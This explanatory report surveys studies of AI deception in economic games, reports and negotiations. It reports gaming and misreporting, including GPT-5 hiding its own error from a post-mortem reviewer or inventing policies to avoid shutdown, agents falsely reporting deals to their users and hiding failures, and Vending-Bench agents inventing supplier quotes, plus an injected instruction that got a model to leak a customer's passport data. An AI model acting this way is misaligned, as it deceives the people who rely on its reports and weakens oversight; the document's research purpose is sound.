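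Kim interprets this as a sign of self-awareness, but the models' expectation that AIs reason further than people do is enough to explain it. Kindness can't explain it, because a guess doesn't give anyone anything. If a model brings the same expectations to the ultimatum game, it will expect that an AI would accept $1 and that a person might refuse $20, so it will offer the person more purely to protect its own share.

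The models' explanations support this interpretation. Araujo and Uhlig found that models often justified very generous offers as a way to avoid refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. They conclude in their revised abstract that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk", but they also caution that such explanations can be unreliable. Fear of refusal also does not explain some of the offers well. The larger Llama offered another AI 97% of $100, but as a responder it was willing to accept about 10% on average.

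A more direct test removes the possibility of refusal. In the dictator game, the proposer divides the money and the other player must accept the split. A proposer who is generous only for fear of refusal should give less here. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave both games to ten models, with 150 runs for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth.

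Only five of the ten models generally offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. DeepSeek-R1 fits the theory best. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game and reasoned openly in the ultimatum game about how little it could offer without being refused. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave away more when refusal was impossible. Fear of refusal can't explain that difference, even if those models cite it in their explanations.

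Polachek and colleagues did not compare human and AI labels, so their results show where generosity comes from in general but not why the label changes it. Testing both labels in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game would help. If calling the other player human raises offers only in the ultimatum game, the likely cause is an expectation that people will refuse low offers. If it raises them in the dictator game too, some other explanation is needed, such as concern for people or a habit of sounding fair.

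### Why generous offers say little about honesty

A model that offers more to people than to AIs might still lie to people more. None of these experiments can test this, because the proposer has no opportunity to lie. The responder knows how much money there is, and the proposer only names a split.

If the game were changed so that only the proposer knew the total, the proposer could lie about it. With $100 to split, it could offer $30 and claim that the total is $60, so that the offer looks like an even split. A responder who would refuse $30 out of $100 might accept it as half of $60.

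In this version, the two explanations for higher offers lead to opposite predictions about lying. A model that cares about people should lie to them less. A model that only expects people to refuse unfair offers has more reason to lie to them, because a lie can win acceptance without a larger share. It has little reason to lie to an AI that it expects to accept any offer. So even a large and reliable effect of the label on offers would not show which counterpart a model is more likely to deceive.

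Testing whether models deceive humans and AIs differently requires games in which models send messages. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compares 18 models in games where a model can announce one action and then take another, which counts as deception if it benefits the model. Running such a game with the other player labeled as a human in some rounds and an AI in others would measure models' honesty, not just their generosity. An experiment that gave GPT-5 both labels and looked for lies also measures honesty.

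## Do models lie more when told the other side is an AI?

In the most direct test so far, GPT-5 deceived a reviewer described as an AI in 94% of runs and a reviewer described as a human in 56%. *Do Models Lie More to Other Models?* (2026) is an experiment that a researcher posted on the online forum LessWrong. Unlike in the studies of offers, the researcher changed whether the reviewer was labeled an AI or a human and then counted deception. However, the task was to write a report for a superior, not to bargain, and GPT-5 was the only model that gave usable results.

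### A report on one's own mistake

GPT-5 played Alex, an AI that leads a team at a fictional analytics firm and has the long-term goal of keeping its team and the company successful. After a failure at the firm, a reviewer is holding a post-mortem to find the cause. Alex can tell that it was at fault because it wrongly cleared a warning flag, and handling the flag properly would have prevented the failure. The reviewer cannot see the evidence for this because it comes from one of Alex's sub-agents (AI assistants that work under it).

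Alex also knows that if it admits the mistake, the firm may shut it down or narrow its job. According to the prompt, the reviewer will take the report at face value and act on it immediately, without an audit. This is meant to keep Alex from lying more to one kind of reviewer just because that reviewer seems less likely to find out. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged whether each report was deceptive. The researcher had checked some of its verdicts by hand, partly to make sure it did not favour one kind of reviewer.

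GPT-5 also deceived the two reviewers in different ways. The researcher sorted about 20 deceptive transcripts from each condition. With a human reviewer, Alex always either left out the flag or said the faulty work had gone out automatically, without its involvement. With an AI reviewer, it did the same in about half of them. In the rest, it attributed the decision to unnamed people, cited a company policy that did not exist, described a review that never took place, or wrote that certain checks had stayed within their limits when they had not.

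These proportions suggest that the gap consists almost entirely of outright lies. If half of the deceptive reports to AI reviewers relied on omission, then omission accounts for 47% of all runs with an AI reviewer and 56% with a human, while fabrication accounts for 47% and 0%. GPT-5 would then have used omission alone about as often with both, and differed mainly in how often it invented things. This estimate is rough. Finding no fabrications in 20 transcripts is compatible with a true share of up to about 14%. The researcher also devised the categories while reading the same transcripts, and warns against relying on the breakdown.

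### A director who reads nothing

GPT-5 may write more impersonally to an AI, with fewer sentences about what "I" did, and a judge could mistake that style for dodging blame. To test this, the researcher ran a version in which the reviewer was always an AI. A director senior to Alex told Alex about the post-mortem but took no part in it and never read the report. The only difference between conditions was whether the director was described as a human or an AI.

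| Reviewer | Director | Runs in which GPT-5 deceived the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 56% |
| AI | None | 94% |
| AI | Human | 58% (29 of 50) |
| AI | AI | 90% (45 of 50) |

The researcher summarises the effect of the director as an odds ratio of about 6.5, meaning that the odds of deception were about 6.5 times as high with an AI director as with a human one. With an AI director, GPT-5 was deceptive 45 times and honest 5 times, so the odds of deception were 45 ÷ 5 = 9. With a human director, it was deceptive 29 times and honest 21 times, so the odds were 29 ÷ 21, or about 1.38.

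GPT-5's rate of lying rose from 58% to 90%, or to about one and a half times as high. The odds ratio is much larger, at six and a half, because honest reports fell from 21 to 5.

Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. If the director's label had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000 (Fisher's exact test). The size of the effect is much less certain. With 50 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.2 to 19 for the odds ratio and about 16 to 48 percentage points for the difference in deception rates.

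### What the director condition rules out

GPT-5 wrote to an AI reviewer through the same channel in both versions, so neither a habit of addressing machines more impersonally nor a belief that AI reviewers are easier to fool can explain the difference. The presence of somebody senior was also not enough to make GPT-5 honest, because the rate was about the same with an AI director as with no director.

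The researcher's best guess is that GPT-5 adjusts its honesty based on whether the ultimate stakeholder is human, regardless of who reads the report. The similar rates with a human director (58%) and a human reviewer (56%) fit that idea, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. If both conditions had 50 runs, the true rates could still differ by nearly 20 points, so the reviewer's identity may matter as well.

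A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 might be more honest whenever a human has addressed it, regardless of who has a stake in the outcome. The director tells Alex about the post-mortem, so in the human version Alex has just received a message from a person. Researchers could test this explanation by mentioning a human director who sends no message. They could also run the combination missing from the table, a human reviewer who works for an AI director. GPT-5 should deceive that reviewer about 90% of the time if its honesty depends on who is ultimately in charge, but the rate should stay below 60% if any human in the story is enough.

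The risk of being caught could still affect GPT-5's behavior, because GPT-5 may not take the prompt's statement that there will be no audit literally. The two versions kept the reviewer's ability to detect lies the same, but not the director's. A director could still ask questions months later, and GPT-5 may treat a human as more likely to do so than an AI.

The all-AI version may also have looked more like a test, since a company run entirely by AIs sounds invented. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being in an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples from Apollo Research's deception tests. Within any one test environment, the samples that showed awareness were not consistently more or less deceptive than the others. This makes suspicion a less likely cause of the gap but does not rule it out, because the LessWrong post does not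 compare how often GPT-5 recognised the test under each label.

The stakeholder explanation also has a weakness, which the researcher acknowledges. The firm presumably has a human chief executive in every condition. If GPT-5 worked out whom its lie would eventually reach, it should take that person into account even when the director is an AI. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the prompt draws GPT-5's attention to a human, not on whether the lie actually affects one.

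### Inflated figures

In the other scenario, Alex's team is underperforming and a rival team may replace it. Alex reports the team's results to either a human manager or an automated review system, and can give the real figures or inflate them. The researcher again found more deception when a machine did the evaluating. Inflating a figure is plainly a lie, and a judge can check it against the real one, so this result makes it less likely that the gap came from how the judge read tone. But the labels match less exactly, because an "automated review system" might be simple software, and GPT-5 may treat entering a number into software differently from telling something to another agent.

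The scenario appears to build on a budget experiment from *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*. GPT-5 led a team whose true performance figure was 71.3%, and it could infer that a budget decision would go its way only if it reported at least 90%. Each condition had 50 runs. GPT-5 inflated the figure about 64% of the time when the team stood to lose its entire $3 million budget, and about 20% of the time when the team could gain $3 million. It never inflated the figure when the budget would stay the same, or when nothing suggested that its report would affect the decision.

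GPT-5 thus lied only when it could gain from lying, so its expectations about each reviewer matter. If it expects a human manager to be more sceptical of a figure than an automated system, it has less to gain from lying to the manager. The post-mortem prompt states that either reviewer will believe the report, so the post-mortem gives better evidence about the effect of the reviewer's label than the performance figures do.

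### Would other models do the same?

*Do Models Lie More to Other Models?* reports unsuccessful attempts with several other models. Claude 4.0 was deceptive in 95 to 100% of runs in every condition. A model that lies to humans 95% of the time can lie to AIs at most 5 percentage points more often, so the experiment could have missed even a strong preference for honesty with people.

The newer models Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.5 recognised the test so often that the researcher could not interpret their behavior, even after several attempts to make the scenario more natural. In the budget experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not lie more to avoid losses, as GPT-5 had, but Sonnet often said that the dilemma was constructed. These models may have become more honest, or they may just be better at noticing tests. Either way, GPT-5's results are not a reliable guide to how the strongest models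 of late 2026 behave.

This may be the only experiment so far that varies the label and measures lying directly. No one has published a replication, a null result, or an opposite result. The lack of contrary findings is only weak support, because few people have looked, and anyone who found no difference would have had less reason to write it up.

There is some reason to expect other models to differ. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed how a model treats various counterparts by training it on different descriptions of people. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on thousands of invented articles and reports. One copy was trained on text describing people as mostly using AI assistants to exploit others, and another on text describing them as mostly using the assistants to help others. Each copy then played a trust game, in which it could send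 up to $10 to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it.

Before deciding how much to send, the models saw a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned generous amounts. The copy trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 to a player described as a person but only $3.70 to one described as a user of an AI assistant. The copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 to each. When the record showed that the other player had kept nearly everything, the copy trained on exploitative users sent a person 8 cents on average. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

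Kumar and colleagues measured trust and money in these games, not lies, but their results suggest that a label's effect depends on what a model has learned about the labeled group. A model that has learned negative associations with people might lie to them as readily as to machines, or more so. GPT-5's greater honesty toward humans could therefore come from its particular training rather than a general trait of language models.

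### From reports to bargaining

Alex owes its employer an honest account of what went wrong, whereas negotiators widely tolerate bluffs about reservation prices. If GPT-5 has learned that convention, it may bluff about its reservation price to both humans and AIs, and be more honest with humans only about other facts. A study of bargaining could then find no difference in bluffs about reservation prices but many more invented rival offers when the counterpart is an AI.

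Alex also has a different motive, since it lies to avoid being shut down, whereas a seller usually lies to get a better price. In the budget experiment, GPT-5's team always ended up with $4 million if it lied and $3 million if it was honest. GPT-5 lied 26% of the time when the budget was about to fall from $4 million, but 2% of the time when it could rise from $3 million. If sellers behave similarly, one that fears losing a sale will lie far more than one that hopes for a slightly better price. The rates of 94% and 56% therefore shouldn't be used to predict how often models lie when bargaining.

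Some of GPT-5's behavior probably does carry over beyond reports. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* found that models in simple strategy games were also generally more likely to misstate their moves when doing so would benefit them. If incentives affect lying in both settings, being told that the other side is an AI may too.

In PieArena, GPT-5 lied to other models in about 23% of its messages, which is odds of about 0.30. Dividing by the odds ratio of 6.5 gives odds of 0.046, so a rough estimate is that GPT-5 would lie to people in about 4% of its messages. The confidence interval for the ratio gives a range of 1.5% to 12%. The ratio may not be the same in bargaining, and GPT-5 may not have recognized the other models in PieArena as AIs. The saved transcripts of GPT-5's sessions with business students could be used to test this prediction.

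If the prediction held, the risk would fall mainly on companies whose agents deal with other agents. The researcher points out that most safety training and testing involves a human, real or simulated, so a model could learn to be honest in those situations and lie freely in others.

The director condition suggests that a seller model should lie less to an AI buyer if it is told that the buyer acts for a person. In the post-mortem, the human director was senior to the process that Alex was deceiving. The nearest equivalent in a sale is the person the AI is buying for. If a human in the background makes a seller more honest, it should lie less to "an AI agent buying a bicycle for a retired teacher" than to "an AI agent", even though the same software reads its messages. Most real AI buyers spend somebody's money, so if mentioning that person makes GPT-5 lie less, owners could benefit from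 having their agents do so.

The comparison is imperfect because the director is also Alex's superior. In a sale, the seller's principal and the buyer's principal are different people with opposing interests. A human behind the buyer might make the seller more honest, while a human behind the seller might make it more aggressive on that person's behalf.

### When the negotiator's own user is present

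*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) examined the seller's side of that question in 11,200 negotiations covering seven games and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The same model negotiated for both sides. In the basic condition, each agent received its user's preferences in writing and then worked alone. In the other condition, one of the agents could consult a "live user", played by GPT-5.6 Terra, during the negotiation and needed that user's consent to the deal.

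Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average, and the share that made at least one false or unsupported statement to the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. About two thirds of this increase remained after the researchers controlled for the greater length of these negotiations. When the user gave no advice and answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you", the rate was still 3.7%, but the gain in earnings disappeared.

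These figures measure accuracy more than honesty. The largest category, misunderstandings, covers errors such as telling the counterpart that it raised its offer by $1,000 when it raised it by $200, from $10,800 to $11,000. The counterpart knows its own offers, so this would be a strange thing to lie about. A smaller category, which rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, comes closer to deception. It includes threats to turn to other buyers in a game that has none. Statements of both kinds had essentially no correlation with earnings, and Pan and colleagues consider them a malfunction rather than a tactic.

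Pan and colleagues separately counted how often an agent bluffed by presenting a flexible preference as a fixed requirement. This rose from 2.9% of negotiations to 17.4%. In one case, a user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. This report counts that as a lie because it contradicts what the agent knew. Pan and colleagues leave such statements out of their misconduct rates because they can be legitimate tactics.

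Longer negotiations explain little of this increase. Agents made 2.9 offers on average without a user and 5.0 with one. If the chance of a bluff per offer had stayed the same, the rate would have risen only to about 5%. A better explanation may be that users gave agents more to exaggerate. In one game, an agent working alone knew only its costs and that more profit was better. A user could add targets, which the agent might then describe as fixed.

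The study did not vary whether the counterpart was human or AI, so it neither supports nor contradicts the GPT-5 result. Together, though, the two results suggest that a person's involvement can make models either more or less honest. GPT-5 deceived the AI reviewer less when a human director was involved, whereas these agents bluffed AI counterparts more when their own user was present.

The agents also misinformed the users they worked for. Pan and colleagues found that in 14.3% of negotiations, the agent gave its user a false report, made up an action or claimed urgency without basis, compared with a 5.5% rate toward AI counterparts. In one negotiation, the user told the agent to propose $42 before agreeing to $43. The agent accepted $43 immediately, then told the user that the other side had held firm. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found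 that agents built on 11 models typically hid failures from their users, for example by guessing results or fabricating files.

The two rates are not comparable, so they don't show that models deceive people more than they deceive AIs. They cover different kinds of statements, and an agent that must ask its user for consent has to describe the deal, which gives it an extra chance to mislead. When Pan and colleagues removed the consent step in a follow-up with four of the models, the rate toward users fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, almost the same as the 4.1% rate toward counterparts.

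## Do stronger models exploit weaker ones, and is deception the means?

Stronger models usually get better prices from weaker ones, but no study shows that they do it mainly by lying. The best-documented causes are ambitious opening prices, well-judged concessions and weaker models' mistakes, such as revealing their price limits. Most of these studies recorded prices rather than lies, so deception could still account for part of the advantage. The studies also varied the gap in general capability between the two models, not whether the counterpart was labeled human or AI.

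### A better price is not proof of a lie

Suppose the bicycle seller is a strong model, the buyer is a weak one, and they agree on $65 instead of $55, the midpoint between their limits of $40 and $70. The seller may have invented a rival bidder. But it may also have opened at $95 and come down slowly while the buyer raised its offer in large steps. Or the buyer may have written, "My budget is $70," and the seller then only had to hold firm.

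The price is $65 in each case, but the seller lies only when it invents a bidder. A buyer that is careless with numbers might even pay $75, above its own limit, without being deceived. To show that deception is the means, a study has to check the seller's statements against its private information and then show that the false ones changed the price.

### Project Deal

The most realistic evidence of a price gap comes from a market that Anthropic ran for its employees in December 2025, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the people they represented.

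Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. People later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, but they learned which market was real only after answering a survey.

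The same items often sold in several markets, so Anthropic could compare their prices. Opus earned $2.68 more per item than Haiku as a seller (p = 0.030) and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (p = 0.015). Each gap was 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Together, the gaps imply that an item would cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus.

These estimates could be somewhat too high. The experiment randomized which model represented each person but not who traded with whom. Anthropic notes that Opus may have been better at finding promising deals, which would benefit its users but is different from getting more out of a given counterpart.

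The published examples suggest that opening prices mattered. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. An exchange between two Opus agents also ended at $65, without either needing to lie. The seller's agent asked for about $75 and volunteered that the bike was ten years old and needed some work, and the buyer's agent had already announced that it could spend up to $100.

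Anthropic did not measure how often agents lied, so a few examples cannot rule lying out. At least one agent made something up. While arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it apologised for a slow reply and blamed a move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. The day with the dog was free, so the story could not have won a better price, but a count of false statements would still have included it. This is one reason that such a count alone cannot show what caused the price gap.

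### Why nobody noticed

People with the weaker agent did not seem to realise they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The fairness averages can hide lopsided deals, because the scale runs in two directions. If half of the deals scored 2 and half scored 6, every deal would be lopsided, but the average would still be 4. The participants' rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them, and 11 preferred Haiku's results. A split that uneven would be common even if people had no preference.

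This is not evidence of deception. Even if both agents were honest, a person who sells a ruby for $35 has no reason to complain unless they learn that it could have sold for $65. User complaints are therefore a poor way to detect either skilled bargaining or lying.

Telling agents to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews, and after accounting for this the effect was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees' agents traded books, reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

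An earlier simulation found price gaps in the same direction. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match, while weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit. These two figures can come from similar price changes, because a small change in price can cause a large change in profit. If a shop buys a phone for $860 and sells it for $1,000, a 2% price cut takes $20 out of a $140 profit, which is about 14%.

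The same article describes a buyer's agent with a budget of $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, $400 over budget. An agent that ignores its own limit can lose money to an honest seller.

### How the strongest bargainer won

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at Yale that shows in more detail how one model can beat another. Five models from 2025 negotiated over 600 product listings. Each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The models could message each other but made binding offers through a separate channel, so the researchers did not have to guess which prices were serious.

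In negotiations where a surplus existed, OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles, with 77.0% as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer. DeepSeek-V3, the weakest seller, took 49.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, took 24.3%. Sellers generally did better because they named the first price.

The models differed most clearly in their opening prices. As a seller, o3 started at about three times its reservation price on average, while the other models started at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than they did, cutting its price in each round by 55% of the gap between its current price and its reservation price. For the bicycle, with a reservation price of $40, a seller following that pattern would open at about $122 and drop to $77 after one round. A buyer might see the $45 reduction as generous, even though the new price would still be more than the buyer could pay.

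Despite this high opening, o3 as a seller closed 95.6% of the deals in which both sides could gain, the highest rate of the five. Flash conceded too much as a buyer, giving up 67% of its remaining room in each round, and still reached agreement least often (86.4%).

None of these tactics requires a lie. Bergemann and colleagues measured prices, deals and the number of rounds, not whether the messages were true, so o3 may also have lied. But lying is unlikely to explain most of its lead. The gap between o3 and DeepSeek-V3 as sellers was 27 percentage points, whereas Zhu and colleagues roughly estimated that constant lying added about 3. Lies may add more when price is the only issue.

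### Sales at a loss

In a third of the listings, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would lose money for at least one side and both models should have walked away. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations (23 out of 200), and Flash did so in 9.5%. Averaged over all five buyers, their rates were 2.3% and 1.9%, exactly one fifth as high, so neither model sold at a loss to any buyer except o3.

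These sales below the seller's limit are the study's strongest evidence that a capable model can push a weaker one into a harmful deal, but ordinary lies don't explain them well. A false claim about a cheaper rival product might persuade a seller that nobody will pay more, but the seller should still prefer no sale to one below its limit. GPT-4.1 and Flash had instructions never to accept such a price, and they seem to have either given way under pressure or lost track of the limit.

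Deception could still have contributed, because the rules allowed buyers to add a side offer to the price. Every model's instructions suggested exploring bonuses and bundles, but the scoring counted only money. A buyer could therefore have persuaded a seller to accept a loss by promising something worthless. Reading the 42 negotiations in which GPT-4.1 or Flash sold to o3 at a loss would show whether this happened, and would take much less work than scoring all 15,000.

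### When the stronger model does not win

The advantage of stronger models is less consistent when the two models come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity of goods and the total payment. Only the buyer knew the demand for the goods, which gave it an obvious fact to lie about.

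Among models from the same company, the more capable one generally took more of the surplus. Buyers got 37.9% of it when GPT-5.2 played both sides, but 35.2% when the weaker GPT-5-mini bought from GPT-5.2. Across companies, a model's maker predicted its share better than its capability did. When selling to the best models from the other two companies, Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27% of the surplus, while Google's best Gemini model kept 48%. Liang and Xu describe the Qwen model as highly capable, so general weakness does not explain its poor results as a seller.

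Qwen models' results against themselves suggest that they tend to concede much of the surplus when selling. When one model played both sides, buyers took 70% of the surplus on average with Qwen models, 50% with Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's models. Both sides are equally capable in same-model play, so a capability gap can't explain these uneven splits. If a Qwen seller does badly against GPT-5.2, it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-5.2 exploited it.

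Capability mattered more for avoiding bad deals. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0% for the most capable group.

Liang and Xu also ran a set of negotiations that allowed only numerical offers, with no messages. Buyers could no longer claim that demand was weak, although they could still hint at it by offering little. If they had been profiting from false claims about demand, removing messages should have reduced their share.

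The results differed by company. Without words, GPT-5-mini buyers' share against copies of themselves rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Talking had apparently cost them money, perhaps because they revealed too much or because the sellers were more persuasive. With Google's two more capable models, sellers got a larger share without words, which fits the idea that buyers had been using words to their advantage. But honest persuasion would produce the same shift, so the restriction measures the value of talking as a whole, not of lying specifically.

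### What makes a model easy to mislead?

Weak bargaining and credulity, the readiness to accept claims one cannot check, are different traits. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested responses to several false claims separately. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has a model negotiate for a user over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. A program with fixed rules plays the counterpart, so every model faces the same opponent.

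Liu ran each of the 205 test situations with seven versions of the counterpart, one cooperative and six that each used a different tactic. Comparing versions of the same situation shows the effect of each tactic. Liu counted a negotiation as a success if the model reached the right outcome, whether a deal or no deal, without a breach of duty. Breaches included accepting less than the user's limit, acting without required approval and revealing confidential information.

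The table gives the average change across 17 open models, in percentage points, compared with the cooperative counterpart.

| Tactic | What the counterpart does | Change in successes | Change in breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| False urgency | Claims that an offer will expire, although later offers are better | 0 | +1 |
| False authority | Invents a legal or policy limit on what it can pay | +1 | 0 |
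| Extraction | Asks for the user's limit, or invents a reason to ask for a private fact | −3 | +4 |
| Injected instruction | Puts an order to the AI inside its message | −12 | +16 |
| Lowball | Opens low and concedes slowly | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | Claims that its offer is final, and may deny that an appeal is possible | −9 | +3 |

False urgency and false authority, both common high-pressure sales tactics, had no detectable effect on breaches (p = 0.25 and p = 0.64).

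However, the measure could miss the most likely harm. Suppose a user allows the agent to accept any refund of $160 or more without asking. The agent could get $190 by waiting, but a false deadline persuades it to take $165. Liu's method counts both results as successes, although the lie cost the user $25. A fair test of false urgency would also compare the average amount the models obtained with and without it.

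A false claim of authority worked much better when it looked like an instruction to the AI. One message was disguised as an automated compliance check that required AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, supplied both. The models seem to have been more at risk from mistaking the counterpart's words for legitimate orders than from false claims about the deal.

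When stonewalling, companies' agents also lied that nobody could review the decision. The models could always appeal, but did so in only 56% of these cases. But the agents also refused to consider evidence until the models appealed, so this refusal may have done as much damage as the lie.

Larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. Liu found no significant relationship between size and any kind of breach within the two model families with enough sizes to compare. Some of the smallest models were among the hardest to hijack. Gemma-4-E2B obeyed 5% of injected instructions, while the larger Gemma-4-12B obeyed 44%. Qwen3.5-0.8B obeyed 15%, and Qwen3.5-9B obeyed 57%. This may be because a model must be fairly good at following instructions before it can follow an injected one.

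Qwen3.5-0.8B had a different weakness. It revealed its user's limit in only 2% of negotiations but accepted a deal worse than that limit in 26%. Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, a mid-sized model, accepted such a deal in 3% of negotiations but revealed the limit in 80%. A study that labels both models "weak" would combine two problems that a dishonest counterpart could exploit in very different ways.

Liu tested open models of up to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), mostly with extended reasoning switched off. The strongest models of late 2026 may respond differently, especially if they can reason at length before answering.

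### Losing money by being too honest

A negotiator can lose more money by revealing its limit than by believing a lie. In one example, Gemma-4-26B-A4B was seeking a credit from an internet provider, whose program had just offered $140. The model proposed $165, but in the same message it threatened a formal complaint unless they could agree on at least $145. The program then offered exactly $145, and the model accepted.

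To measure how much revealing the user's limit hurts the outcome, Liu added a sentence stating the limit to the model's first message, visible only to the counterpart. Liu compared pairs of negotiations, with and without the sentence, in which both ended in a deal and the model had not otherwise revealed the limit. On a scale where 0 is the user's limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could get, the added sentence lowered the outcome by 0.30 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.32 for Qwen3.5-4B.

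A real counterpart might take less advantage of the information. Liu's program always responds to a revealed limit by offering exactly that amount and refusing to move. Liu acknowledges that this is harsher than the behavior of current models, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that these models often fail to exploit a limit they know. The result still shows how a strong seller could take most of the surplus from a buyer who reveals their limit, without lying.

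### Testing whether lies cause the gap

There is little direct evidence on whether a seller lies more when the buyer is weaker. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) told one large model to hide a defect in a used car. They counted somewhat more deception flags when the buyer was weaker (108, 103 and 83 per 100 negotiations, from the weakest buyer to the strongest), but did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

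Even a clear difference in lie rates would not show how much a model gains by lying. An experiment could measure that by having a strong seller negotiate with both a weak buyer and an equally strong one. In half of the negotiations, the buyer would read the seller's messages unchanged. In the rest, a checker that knows the seller's private information would first remove any false statements.

Suppose that, with messages unchanged, the strong seller gets $62 for the bicycle from the weak buyer and $56 from the strong buyer, a gap of $6. Removing the false statements lowers the prices to $60 and $55.50, which shrinks the gap to $4.50. Lies would then account for $1.50, or a quarter, of the original gap. The rest would come from other causes, including misleading omissions, which a check for false statements would miss.

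Such an experiment would need about 3,600 negotiations, roughly 890 in each of the four conditions, to have 80% power to detect a $1.50 change in the gap, assuming a standard deviation in prices of about $8. Bergemann and colleagues ran more than four times as many.

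## Whom does one model deceive when it deals with customers, suppliers and rivals at once?

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the startup Andon Labs, Claude models running a simulated vending business have deceived suppliers, customers and rival AIs. The lie that recurs from one Claude version to the next is an invented quote from a competing supplier. Although a model deals with several kinds of counterpart in the same run, the test does not show which kind it is most willing to deceive, because each gives it different things to lie about.

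### A year of running a vending machine

The model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, keeps the machine stocked and sets the prices. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, adds that the model owes a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Only the final bank balance counts towards the score, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as an average over five runs.

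The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, so it can be deceived as well as deceive others. Customers ask for refunds on faulty items. Paying a refund lowers the score, and so does the cost of generating a reply.

In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. *Andon Labs*, a web page about Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt warning that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" after the year ends and that the others face shutdown. An agent can complain to management about a rival, but in the July 2026 contest every complaint brought only the same automatic reply.

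According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in that contest knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms such as "Owen" hid which model ran each machine. Published accounts do not describe the agents being told whether suppliers and customers were people or software. A model might assume either, and its assumption could affect how it treats them.

### Claude Opus 5 against two rivals

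The July contest put Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 behaved worst on most of the measures Andon Labs reported, but it does not seem to have won. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

Several news reports say instead that Opus 5 won with a record $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes that figure to the competitive test, but TechFeed attributes it to five runs without rivals. TechFeed's version is more convincing, because the TechRepublic article also says that Sol won.

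When dealing with suppliers, Opus 5 invented lower quotes from their competitors to push the price down. This is the bicycle seller's lie with the roles reversed, and it works only if the supplier cannot check the quote. TechRepublic does not report how many quotes Opus 5 invented or how much money they saved.

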